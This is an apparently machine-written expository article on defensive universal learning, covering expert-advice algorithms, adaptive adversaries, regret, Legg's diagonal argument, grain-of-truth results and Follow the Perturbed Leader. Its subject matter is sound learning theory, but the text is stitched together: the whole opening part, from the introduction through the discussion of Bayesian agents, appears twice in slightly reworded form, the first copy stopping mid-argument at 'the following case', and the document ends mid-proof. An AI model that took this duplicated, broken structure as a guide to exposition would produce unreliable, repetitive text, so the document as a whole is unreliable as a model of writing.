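# Defensive universal learning: protecting a general learner against adversaries that exploit its predictable behaviour

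## A learner, its experts and its opponents

Defensive universal learning is a topic in the theory of sequential decision making, which studies algorithms that make a series of choices and learn from the results. A universal learner is a single algorithm for every problem of this kind, such as predicting a sequence or playing a repeated game. Some of these problems include an opponent who controls the outcomes. If the opponent can predict the learner's next move, it can arrange for that move to be a bad one, so a universal learner needs a defence against such opponents.

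The term "defensive universal learning" comes from Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter's *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (2005), but the ideas are older. In the 1950s James Hannan and David Blackwell looked for strategies that secure a good average payoff in a repeated game whatever the other side does. Around 1990 computer scientists turned much the same question into a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice, from which Poland and Hutter took their setting.

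### One round of play

The learner, or master algorithm, has a set of experts to draw on. An expert is any strategy that recommends an action each round. It can be as crude as "always play heads" (de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, remark that some experts deserve the name "novice"), or it can be a long program that computes its advice from the whole history. A round then goes like this:

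1. Every expert recommends an action.
2. The adversary assigns each expert a loss, usually a number between 0 and 1.
3. The learner picks one expert, takes the recommended action and suffers that expert's loss.
4. The learner gets some feedback about the losses.

"Adversary" is the usual term for whatever produces the losses, whether that is the weather, a market or a rival player. It must commit to its choice before the learner reveals its move, but the theory places few other limits on it. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) allows it unlimited computing power and random choices of its own. The adversary may also know the learner's code, but not the results of random draws the learner has yet to make.

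Some authors count rewards where others count losses, which only flips the sign. Poland and Hutter let the upper limit on losses grow slowly so that they can later add up the losses of many rounds and treat the sum as a single loss.

### Two games

In Matching Pennies, each player hides a coin with heads or tails up, and both reveal at once. The learner loses 1 if the opponent has guessed its move and 0 otherwise. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) uses rewards of 4 and 0 instead, which changes only the units. The players' interests are strictly opposed, so neither can gain by cooperating. If the learner has two experts, "always heads" and "always tails", an opponent who guesses heads assigns a loss of 1 to the first and 0 to the second.

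The Prisoner's Dilemma differs in that both players can do well together. Two suspects in separate rooms can each cooperate with the other by keeping silent or defect by talking. These are the learner's rewards in Poland and Hutter's version; the opponent's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 4 | 1 |

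Defecting scores one point more than cooperating in that round, whatever the opponent does. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point, while if both cooperate, each gets 3. When the game repeats, the opponent can base its moves on what the learner has done. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

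Poland and Hutter simulated these games with a complete set of experts. Each expert is a lookup table that prescribes a move after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, which makes 2⁴ = 16 tables. They include "always defect", "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat, except that every expert opens with a random move.

### Regret

The usual yardstick is regret: the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert on the same sequence of losses. With L(T) for a total after T rounds,

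regret(T) = L_learner(T) − min over experts i of L_i(T).

Suppose that in 100 rounds of Matching Pennies the opponent guesses heads 60 times. "Always tails" loses the other 40 rounds. A learner that lost 50 rounds has a regret of 10, or 0.1 per round.

Nobody knows in advance which expert will turn out best, so a learner incurs some regret while finding out. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If it grows like the square root of T, it is around 100 after ten thousand rounds and 1,000 after a million, but regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A learner is asymptotically optimal if, for every expert i, the difference (L_learner(T) − L_i(T))/T is at most zero in the limit, with probability one. Poland and Hutter note that this property is sometimes called Hannan consistency, in particular when the limit is exactly zero. The limit can be negative because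 a learner that switches between experts at the right moments may beat every individual expert.

Regret measures a learner's performance relative to its experts, so if all the experts are bad, a learner can have no regret and still lose nearly every round. The obvious remedy is to add more experts.

### What the opponent knows and what the learner sees

An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses before the first round. In Matching Pennies, such an opponent writes down a sequence of heads and tails before the game, perhaps by tossing a coin, and then plays it in order. An adaptive adversary chooses each round's losses after seeing the learner's earlier moves. For example, the opponent might keep a tally and always guess the face that the learner has shown most often. These definitions have hardly changed in twenty years. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) and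 *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) both use them, and the latter chooses the adaptive adversary because it is the stronger of the two.

Arora and colleagues write the loss in round t as a function of all the learner's moves up to and including that round, and classify adversaries by how far back the loss depends on those moves. If only the current move matters, the adversary is oblivious. If the current move and the m before it matter, the adversary has memory m. Tit-for-tat has memory 1. A fully adaptive adversary has unlimited memory, so the learner's first move can affect the losses in all later rounds.

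Against an oblivious adversary, a learner can draw its random noise once, at the start, and keep it. An adversary that sees the learner's past decisions could gradually infer that noise, so *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) requires a fresh draw in every round against such an adversary.

A second distinction is between passive and reactive problems. In a passive problem, the learner's action affects only its current loss. Forecasting rain is passive because the forecast does not change the weather. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (Farias and Megiddo, 2004) describes a reactive environment as one that "responds to the actions of an agent rather than evolving obliviously". The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. Over 100 rounds, a learner that always cooperates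 earns 300 points, while one that always defects earns 103 (4 in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining 99).

Tit-for-tat is thus both an adaptive adversary and a reactive environment, and the two notions overlap a good deal. "Adaptive" describes what the opponent may take into account, while "reactive" is used when the learner should care about the later effects of its moves.

Ordinary regret does not measure such consequences. The learner that always defects has met the opponent's moves C, D, D, D and so on, and no expert would have scored more than 103 against that fixed sequence, so the learner's regret is zero. De Farias and Megiddo made this criticism of the experts algorithms of their day, and Arora and colleagues sharpened it. They point out that, against an adaptive adversary, regret compares the learner with someone who plays other moves while the adversary keeps responding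 to the learner's real ones. They also describe how a learner can achieve low regret by finding an action that the adversary always punishes in the next round, whatever the learner does then, and playing it repeatedly. The learner's loss grows, but so does the loss of every expert in the comparison. Their alternative, policy regret, compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had played the other strategy all along.

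The third distinction is between full feedback and bandit feedback. With full feedback, the learner finds out after each round what every expert would have lost. Monderer and Tennenholtz, in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making*, give the example of an investor who trades a stock index. Once the day's change is public, he can calculate what any other trade would have earned. They contrast him with a newly married man who makes either tea or coffee before his wife comes home. If he observes only how she likes the drink he made, he learns nothing directly about the other one. This is bandit feedback, named after the gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who sees only what the chosen machine pays. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) notes that learning with bandit feedback against an oblivious adversary is usually called the nonstochastic,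 or adversarial, multi-armed bandit problem.

Poland and Hutter explain that bandit feedback is close to unavoidable in reactive problems, because the learner's past moves affect what each expert would earn now. Suppose the learner defected against tit-for-tat in the first round and is told that "always cooperate" would have earned 3 in the second. That is true of a game in which this expert had played from the start. In the actual game, tit-for-tat is about to retaliate for the learner's defection, so the same expert would earn 0. Poland and Hutter therefore discard reports about experts the learner did not follow and use only the result of the one it did.

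### Infinitely many experts

With only a few experts, it is natural to give each of the n experts the same prior weight, w = 1/n, which expresses how much credit it has before play begins. Experts in an infinite list cannot all have the same weight, because the weights must be positive and sum to at most 1, and repeating any positive weight forever, however small, makes the sum infinite. Even quite ordinary lists are infinite. Hutter and Poland mention experts that extrapolate data with a polynomial of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on.

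So some experts have to start with less weight than others. One of Hutter and Poland's examples amounts to giving the i-th expert the weight 0.607/i². The first gets about 0.61, the second 0.15 and the tenth 0.006, and the whole infinite list adds up to just under 1. They define the complexity of an expert with weight w as k = −ln w, which is large when the weight is small. With full feedback, the regret against an expert can usually be bounded in terms of its complexity, so the bound still covers experts far down the list, but the learner may take longer to match them.

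The largest list of experts worth considering contains all computer programs. Poland and Hutter fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and turn each program into an expert. To get an expert's advice, the learner writes the history of the game on the machine's input tape, runs the program and reads the recommendation from the output. If there are only two actions, the first bit of the output is enough. This universal expert class contains every computable strategy, including each of the lookup tables above (once some rule settles its opening move) and any statistical method that can be coded.

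A program of L bits has weight 2⁻ᴸ. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, which corresponds to a complexity of about 6.9, and each further bit halves the weight. Prefix machines keep the sum of the weights to at most 1 by allowing no valid program to be the beginning of another. Without this rule, the 2ᴸ strings of each length L would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The construction follows Ray Solomonoff's universal prior for predicting sequences, and it favours simple strategies without excluding complicated ones.

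Some programs never finish, and no general method can tell which. In *Fundamental Research for Knowledge Federation*, Poland and Zeugmann assign a fixed default decision to any program that never answers. This makes the class well defined but leaves the learner uncomputable, because no algorithm can always determine when to stop waiting for an answer. A time limit that grows with the rounds solves this in practice, and Poland and Hutter suggest 2ᵗ computing steps in round t. The learner then competes with all strategies that keep to the limit, which is a slightly weaker guarantee than competing with all programs.

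### Experts or models of the world

One can also build a universal learner from hypotheses about the environment, as Hutter had already done with the Bayesian agent AIξ. AIξ starts with a class of possible environments, each with a prior weight. It averages their predictions by weight into a mixture, ξ, updates the weights as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the best expected total over the rounds ahead.

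Suppose the class contains two opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat and "always defect", each with weight one half. If the opponent cooperates in the first round, that rules out "always defect", and all the weight moves to tit-for-tat. If the agent also cooperated in that round, it can expect 24 points from steady cooperation over the next eight rounds and 11 from steady defection. So it cooperates, which a learner comparing single rounds would not do. But this planning takes a lot of computation, because even eight rounds with two moves a side allow 4⁸ = 65,536 continuations.

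In the universal version, the class contains all environments that a program can describe, again with more weight on the simpler ones. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that if any single policy reaches the optimal average reward in the long run in every environment of the class, then the Bayesian agent does too. The optimal reward is the best that anyone who knew the environment could achieve, which is a much higher standard than the best expert on a list.

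But the true environment has to be in the class. Poland and Hutter do not regard this as a serious constraint for prediction when the class covers everything computable, which seems fair if the environment is not adversarial. I am less comfortable with the assumption when the learner faces opponents, if only because of the following case.

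## A learner, its experts and its opponents

Defensive universal learning is a topic in the theory of sequential decision making, the study of algorithms that make a series of choices and learn from the results. A universal learner is a single algorithm for every problem of this kind, such as predicting a sequence or playing a repeated game. It must be defensive because some of these problems include an opponent who controls the outcomes. If the opponent can predict the learner's next move, it can arrange for that move to be a bad one.

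The term "defensive universal learning" comes from Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter's *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (2005), but the ideas behind it are older. In the 1950s, James Hannan and David Blackwell looked for strategies that secure a good average payoff in a repeated game whatever the other side does. Around 1990, computer scientists developed much the same question into prediction with expert advice, the branch of machine learning from which Poland and Hutter took their setting.

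### One round of play

The learner, or master algorithm, has a set of experts to draw on. An expert is any strategy that recommends an action each round. It can be as crude as "always play heads" (de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, remark that some experts deserve the name "novice"), or it can be a long program that computes its advice from the whole history. A round then goes like this:

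1. Every expert recommends an action.
2. The adversary assigns each expert a loss, usually a number between 0 and 1.
3. The learner picks one expert, takes the recommended action and suffers that expert's loss.
4. The learner gets some feedback about the losses.

Whatever produces the losses is usually called the "adversary", whether it is the weather, a market or a rival player. It must commit to its choice before the learner reveals its move. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, allow it unlimited computing power and random choices of its own. It may also know the learner's code, but not the results of coin tosses the learner has yet to make.

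Some authors count rewards instead of losses, which only flips the sign. Poland and Hutter also let the upper limit on the losses grow slowly over time, because they later want to treat the sum of the losses over many rounds as a single loss.

### Two games

In Matching Pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and both reveal their coins at once. The learner loses 1 if the opponent has guessed its move and 0 otherwise. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) uses rewards of 4 and 0 instead, which changes only the units. One player's win is the other's loss, so they can't both gain by cooperating. Suppose the learner has two experts, "always heads" and "always tails". An opponent who guesses heads assigns a loss of 1 to "always heads" and 0 to "always tails".

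In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, both players can do well together. Two suspects in separate rooms can each cooperate with the other by keeping silent or defect by talking. These are the learner's rewards in Poland and Hutter's version; the opponent's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 4 | 1 |

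Whatever the opponent does, defecting earns a player one point more in that round than cooperating. Yet each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. When the game repeats, the opponent can make its behaviour depend on the learner's earlier moves. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which the opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

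Poland and Hutter simulated these games with a small, complete set of experts. A round has four possible outcomes, and each expert is a lookup table that gives one of two moves to play after each outcome, so there are 2⁴ = 16 experts. They include "always defect", "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat, except that every expert opens with a random move.

### Regret

The usual yardstick is regret: the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert on the same sequence of losses. With L(T) for a total after T rounds,

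regret(T) = L_learner(T) − min over experts i of L_i(T).

Suppose that in 100 rounds of Matching Pennies the opponent guesses heads 60 times. "Always tails" loses only the 40 rounds in which the opponent guesses tails. A learner that loses 50 rounds has a regret of 10, or 0.1 per round.

Nobody knows in advance which expert will turn out best, so a learner must expect some regret while it finds out. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If regret grows like the square root of T, it is around 100 after ten thousand rounds and 1,000 after a million, but regret per round drops from 0.01 to 0.001. A learner is asymptotically optimal if, with probability one, (L_learner(T) − L_i(T))/T is at most zero in the limit for every expert i. Poland and Hutter note that this property is sometimes called Hannan consistency, particularly when the limit is exactly zero. The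 limit can be negative because a learner that switches between experts at the right moments may do better than any single expert.

Regret measures how well a learner does relative to its experts, so if all the experts are bad, the learner can have no regret and still lose nearly every round. The obvious remedy is to add more experts.

### What the opponent knows and what the learner sees

An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses before the first round. In Matching Pennies, this is an opponent who writes down a list of heads and tails before the game, perhaps by tossing a coin, and then plays them in order. An adaptive adversary chooses each round's losses after seeing the learner's earlier moves, like an opponent who keeps a tally and always guesses the face the learner has shown most often. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) and *Online Conformal Abstention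 Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) both use these definitions, and the latter assumes an adaptive adversary because it is the stronger of the two.

Arora and colleagues rank adversaries by how many of the learner's past moves can affect the current loss. They write the loss in round t as a function of all the learner's moves up to and including that round. If the loss depends only on the current move, the adversary is oblivious. If it depends on the current move and the m before it, the adversary has memory m. Tit-for-tat has memory 1. A fully adaptive adversary has unlimited memory, so the learner's first move can affect the loss in every later round.

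Against an oblivious adversary, a learner can draw its random noise once, at the start, and reuse it in every round. An adversary that sees the learner's past decisions could gradually infer that noise, so Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, require a fresh draw each round in that case.

Problems can be passive or reactive. In a passive problem, the learner's action affects only its current loss. Forecasting rain is passive because the forecast does not change the weather. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (Farias and Megiddo, 2004) describes a reactive environment as one that "responds to the actions of an agent rather than evolving obliviously". The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. A learner that always cooperates earns 300 points in 100 rounds. One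 that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining 99, for a total of 103.

Tit-for-tat is thus both an adaptive adversary and a reactive environment, and in general the two notions overlap a good deal. "Adaptive" describes what the opponent may take into account, while we call an environment "reactive" when the learner should care about the later effects of its moves.

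Ordinary regret leaves such consequences out. The learner that always defects has met one cooperative move and then 99 defections. Against that fixed sequence, no expert would have scored more than the learner's 103, so its regret is zero. De Farias and Megiddo made this complaint about the experts algorithms of their day, and Arora and colleagues made it more precise. They point out that, against an adaptive adversary, regret compares the learner with someone who secretly plays other moves while the adversary keeps responding to the learner's real ones. Perversely, a learner can then achieve low regret by repeating an action that the adversary always punishes in the next round, whatever the learner plays in that round. The learner's loss grows, but so does that of every expert in the comparison. Their alternative, policy regret, compares the learner's result with what would have happened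 had it played the other strategy all along.

Learners also differ in the feedback they receive. With full feedback, the learner finds out after each round what every expert would have lost. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making*, Monderer and Tennenholtz give the example of an investor who trades a stock index. Once the day's change is public, he can calculate what any other trade would have earned. They contrast him with a newly married man who makes either tea or coffee before his wife comes home. If he observes only how she likes the drink he made, he learns nothing directly about the other one. He has only bandit feedback, a term that refers to a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who sees only what the chosen machine pays. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) notes that learning with bandit feedback against an oblivious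 adversary is called the nonstochastic, or adversarial, multi-armed bandit problem.

Poland and Hutter explain why bandit feedback is close to unavoidable in reactive problems. Suppose the learner defected against tit-for-tat in the first round and is then told that "always cooperate" would have earned 3 in the second. That would be true if this expert had played from the start. But after the learner's defection the opponent is about to retaliate, so following the expert in the second round would earn 0. Poland and Hutter therefore discard all such reports and use only the result of the expert the learner followed.

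### Infinitely many experts

Each expert gets a prior weight w, a number that expresses how much credit it has before play begins. The weights must be positive and sum to at most 1. With only a few experts, it is natural to treat them all alike and give each of the n experts the weight w = 1/n. Equal weights are impossible for an infinite list, because the same positive weight added infinitely many times has an infinite sum. Even quite ordinary lists can be infinite. Hutter and Poland mention experts that extrapolate data with a polynomial of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on.

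So some experts must start with less weight than others. One of Hutter and Poland's examples amounts to giving the i-th expert the weight 0.607/i². The first gets about 0.61, the second 0.15 and the tenth 0.006, and the infinite list adds up to just under 1. They define the complexity of an expert with weight w as k = −ln w, so a smaller weight means a higher complexity. With full feedback, theorems usually bound the regret against an expert in terms of its complexity. The learner is still compared with experts far down the list, but it may take longer to match them.

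The largest list of experts worth considering is the list of all computer programs. Poland and Hutter fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and turn each program into an expert. The learner gets an expert's advice by writing the history of the game on the machine's input tape, running the program and reading the recommendation from the output. If there are only two actions, the first bit of the output is enough. This universal expert class contains every computable strategy, from "always heads" to any statistical method that can be programmed.

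A program of length L bits has weight 2⁻ᴸ. A 10-bit program therefore has weight 1/1,024, which corresponds to a complexity of about 6.9, and each further bit halves the weight. For the weights to sum to at most 1, no valid program may be the beginning of another, a rule built into "prefix" machines. Without this rule, the 2ᴸ strings of length L would have a total weight of 1 for every L. The weighting follows the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff devised for predicting sequences, and it favours simple strategies without excluding complicated ones.

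Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify them all. Poland and Zeugmann, in *Fundamental Research for Knowledge Federation*, assign a fixed default decision to any program that never answers. This makes the class well defined but leaves the learner uncomputable, since no computation can always determine when to stop waiting. The practical fix is a time limit that grows with the rounds; Poland and Hutter suggest 2ᵗ computing steps in round t. The learner then competes with all strategies that keep to the limit, which is a slightly weaker claim than competing with all programs.

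### Experts or models of the world

Another way to build a universal learner is from hypotheses about the environment, as Hutter had already done with AIξ, a Bayesian agent. AIξ starts with a class of possible environments, each with a prior weight. It averages their predictions by weight into a mixture, ξ, revises the weights as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the best expected total over the rounds ahead.

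Suppose the class contains two opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat and "always defect", each with weight one half. Both players cooperate in the first round, which rules out "always defect" and moves all the weight to tit-for-tat. The agent can now compare plans for the next eight rounds: steady cooperation brings 24 points and steady defection brings 11. A learner that compared only single rounds would miss this advantage. But planning takes a lot of computation, because eight rounds with two moves a side already allow 4⁸ = 65,536 continuations.

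In the universal version, the class contains all environments that a program can describe, again with more weight on the simpler ones. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that if a single policy reaches the optimal average reward in the long run in every environment of the class, then the Bayesian agent does too. The optimal reward is the best that anyone who knew the environment could achieve, which is a much higher standard than the reward of the best expert on a list.

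But the guarantee requires the true environment to be in the class. Poland and Hutter do not regard this as a serious constraint on prediction when the class covers everything computable, and that seems fair if the environment is not working against the learner. A hostile opponent with two possible moves, however, could consult the mixture ξ and always make the move to which ξ gives the lower probability. The mixture's predictions converge to the truth whenever the truth is in the class. Against this opponent they never converge, so the opponent cannot be in the class, and the guarantee does not cover the kind of adversary that a defensive learner has to fear.

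Experts algorithms assume nothing about where the losses come from. Their guarantees hold in the worst case, even against adaptive adversaries, and Poland and Hutter call expert advice "in a sense the stronger prediction strategy" for passive problems. But the algorithms are guaranteed only to do about as well as the best expert, not to do well in absolute terms. Poland and Zeugmann add that these algorithms do not estimate probabilities and will probably predict less well than a Bayesian method when good estimates are available.

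In 2005 Poland and Hutter tried to combine the generality of AIξ with the guarantees of expert advice. De Farias and Megiddo had already handled reactive problems with a finite set of experts, but they gave no rate of convergence. Poland and Hutter wanted a learner with a known rate that could use all programs as experts, learn from bandit feedback and perform well against an adaptive adversary. It was meant to do as well in the long run as any computable strategy, judged on the game actually played. Their algorithm, Follow or Explore (FoE), usually follows the expert whose record is best after random noise is added, and occasionally tries an expert at random.

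## Why a predictable learner loses and how randomising protects it

A deterministic learner's program and the history of the game determine its next move. In Matching Pennies, an opponent with a copy of the program can run it on the history so far, see the learner's next move and match it. The learner then has a loss of 1 in every round, for a total of T over T rounds.

One of the two constant experts does much better than the learner, which loses a point every round. When the learner guesses heads, "always heads" loses a point and "always tails" does not, and the reverse happens when it guesses tails. After T rounds the two experts' losses add up to T, so the better expert has lost at most T/2. The learner's regret is therefore at least T − T/2 = T/2, or half a point per round however long the game lasts, so no deterministic learner can be asymptotically optimal in this game.

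More experts increase the regret that an adversary can force if it can assign losses freely. Each round, the adversary gives a loss of 1 to the expert that the learner is about to follow and 0 to all the others. The learner therefore loses T in total, and the n experts' totals again add up to T. The best expert loses at most T/n, so the regret is at least (1 − 1/n)T. With 16 experts, that is about 94% of the number of rounds.

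Because the learner uses no randomness, the opponent can play the whole match beforehand against its copy of the learner, write down the guesses, and repeat them in the real match without watching it. So an oblivious adversary can do this as well as an adaptive one.

The attack works only if the learner has to make all-or-nothing moves. Poland's *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits* makes an exception for problems with a continuous range of decisions and a convex loss. For example, suppose a rain forecaster's loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1). A forecaster who answers 0.5 every day loses half a point a day whatever the weather, without any randomness. A player who has to show heads or tails can't do this because there is no middle option.

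### A computable opponent for every computable learner

One might hope that a sufficiently sophisticated learner would be too hard to simulate. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that sophistication doesn't help. Let p be any program that reads a finite string of bits and predicts the next one. Now define a sequence by

x₁ = 1 − p(empty string), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

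The predictor is wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by running p and flipping its output, which takes only p and a few fixed instructions. The sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it, therefore exceeds that of p by at most a constant. Hilary Putnam had already used a diagonal argument of this kind in 1963.

In Matching Pennies, the predicted bit corresponds to the coin that the learner shows, and the true bit to the face that would have won. The sequence of winning faces is computable, so some program plays it and never loses. The learner's regret compared with all computable strategies is therefore T, not just T/2.

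Legg also concludes that a powerful predictor can't be simple. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. To learn every sequence of complexity up to n, a predictor must itself have a complexity of roughly n or more, because every predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself. The result also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time, since flipping a predicted bit takes almost no time. A bigger computer therefore protects a learner only if its opponent can't get one too.

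If the predictor randomises its predictions, the opponent can still simulate it, estimate the probability of each prediction and choose the bit it is less likely to predict. The predictor then does no better than chance. Legg concludes that randomising does not avoid the basic problem, which is right if the goal is to predict the sequence. But chance is a large improvement for a defensive learner, which then loses half of the rounds instead of all of them.

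A learner that chooses by flipping a fair coin still does poorly. Against an opponent who guesses heads every time, it loses half the rounds on average, while "always tails" loses none, so its expected regret is again T/2. The learner has to be unpredictable and still use what it observes.

### The Bayesian agent and the grain of truth

The Bayesian agent AIξ is vulnerable to the attack even though it reasons about its opponents. It picks the move with the highest expected reward, and a coin toss between a better and a worse move can only lower that expectation. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, accordingly remark that one can always choose a deterministic value-maximising policy. An opponent that can simulate an agent with such a policy wins every round of Matching Pennies.

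This doesn't contradict the agent's optimality theorem, because the simulating opponent, like the one that defies the mixture ξ, lies outside the agent's class. In the universal case, the agent averages over everything programs can describe and is not computable, so an opponent that simulates it isn't computable either.

Game theorists met the same difficulty with two Bayesian players who try to learn each other's strategies. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players, in an infinitely repeated game that both know, end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Their proof requires each player's prior to give positive probability to what the other actually does, a condition they called a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose priors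 cover that class.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that contains the best response of a Bayesian player who believes the other player's strategy is in the class. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on; one strategy has no fixed round and only waits for a defection. The Bayesian player's best response is to cooperate until the danger of an imminent defection grows too large and then defect for good. If tit-for-tat is added to the class, the best response is no longer in it. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

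Their solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. A question consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle answers 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if with probability less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Random answers let the oracle avoid the contradiction in the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow a random answer at that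 value. This is the only consistent way for the oracle to answer.

An agent with access to this oracle can ask which of two moves has the higher expected value and follow the answer. When the moves are equally good, the oracle's answer may be random, so the agent's choice may be too. Leike and colleagues prove that the class of all environments computable with the oracle contains the Bayesian mixture over that class, and that an optimal policy for the mixture is also computable with the oracle. Two such agents can therefore include each other among their hypotheses.

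*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, for known repeated games. According to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, the 2016 work concentrated on unknown games and did not fully state or prove this solution (Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers). Wyeth and colleagues find it particularly surprising that the players can arrive at equilibria in which they randomise, although Bayesian decision theory does not require them to.

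If the players don't know the game, even a grain of truth may not be enough for them to approach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues construct a match of Matching Pennies in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads. The second player wants the coins to differ, so it wins a third of the rounds. It could win all of them by showing tails, tails, heads, but it never tries because its prior gives a high probability that any departure from its routine leads to zero reward forever. Agents that use Thompson sampling draw a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act as if it were true, which makes them explore enough to approach equilibrium.

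I would not put much weight on reflective oracles for protecting a learner today. The results describe behaviour in the limit, and they cover opponents inside the class. The oracle is "limit-computable", meaning a program can approximate it with answers that eventually stop changing, but nobody can tell when they have stopped. Any approximation that we can run is an ordinary program, and if it is deterministic, Legg's construction produces an opponent that beats it every time.

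### Following the leader

Experts algorithms start from the simpler idea of following the expert with the lowest total loss so far. This fails badly even against an adversary that knows nothing about the learner. Hutter and Poland repeat a two-expert example from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala.

| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Leader before the round | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | tie | 1/2 or 0 |
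| 2 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |

The pattern continues. After 101 rounds A has lost 50.5 and B has lost 50, but the learner has lost at least 100. This happens because the half point in the first round keeps the experts half a point apart, so every loss of 1 changes the leader, and the learner always switches to the expert that is about to lose.

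A learner that ignored the record and tossed a coin would have lost about 50 points here. The record is still useful in general, and if B were 50 points ahead, the learner should follow B. But following the leader treats a lead of half a point the same as a lead of 50.

### Adding noise to the record

Follow the Perturbed Leader (FPL) adds random noise to the experts' past results before choosing the leader, so a small lead has little effect on the choice but a large one still decides it. The idea goes back to Hannan in 1957. Kalai and Vempala published a simpler proof in 2003 and improved the bound by changing the distribution of the noise. Hutter and Poland extended the analysis to experts with unequal weights.

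With full feedback, a round of FPL goes like this, where Lᵢ(t−1) is expert i's total loss before round t and kᵢ is its complexity:

1. Draw a random number qᵢ ≥ 0 for each expert from the exponential distribution, so that the probability of qᵢ ≥ x is e⁻ˣ. The average draw is 1.
2. Give each expert the score ηLᵢ(t−1) + kᵢ − qᵢ.
3. Follow the expert with the lowest score.
4. Observe the losses of all experts and add them to the totals.

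The learning rate η is a positive number that controls how much past losses count relative to the noise. The complexity kᵢ penalises experts with little prior weight. It also lets the rule work with an infinite list of experts, which might otherwise have no lowest score.

With two experts of equal weight, FPL follows the one that is d points behind with probability ½e^(−ηd). If η = 0.1 and the gap is half a point, as in the table, FPL follows the trailing expert 47.6% of the time and the leader 52.4% of the time. Its expected loss over the 101 rounds is 52.7, so its regret is about 2.7 instead of 50 or more. If the gap grows to 50 points at the same η, FPL follows the trailing expert only 0.3% of the time.

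### Why the regret stays small

The proof compares FPL with an imaginary learner that sees the current round's losses before it moves, which Poland and Hutter call IFPL, for "infeasible" FPL. IFPL uses the same rule with round t already included in the totals, so it picks the i with the lowest ηLᵢ(t) + kᵢ − qᵢ. Let B be the largest possible loss in one round. Suppose for now that the adversary is oblivious, η is constant and the learner draws its noise once, before round 1.

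**IFPL against the best expert.** If we count (kᵢ − qᵢ)/η as a loss that expert i suffers in an extra round 0, IFPL always follows the expert with the lowest total loss up to and including the current round. Such a learner never ends with a higher total loss than the final leader. The proof is by induction. Suppose the learner's total after round T−1 is no higher than the leader's. Then it is also no higher than that of expert J, which the learner follows in round T. Both suffer the same loss in round T, so the learner's total is still no higher than J's, and J is now the leader.

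Taking the extra round out again gives, for every expert i,

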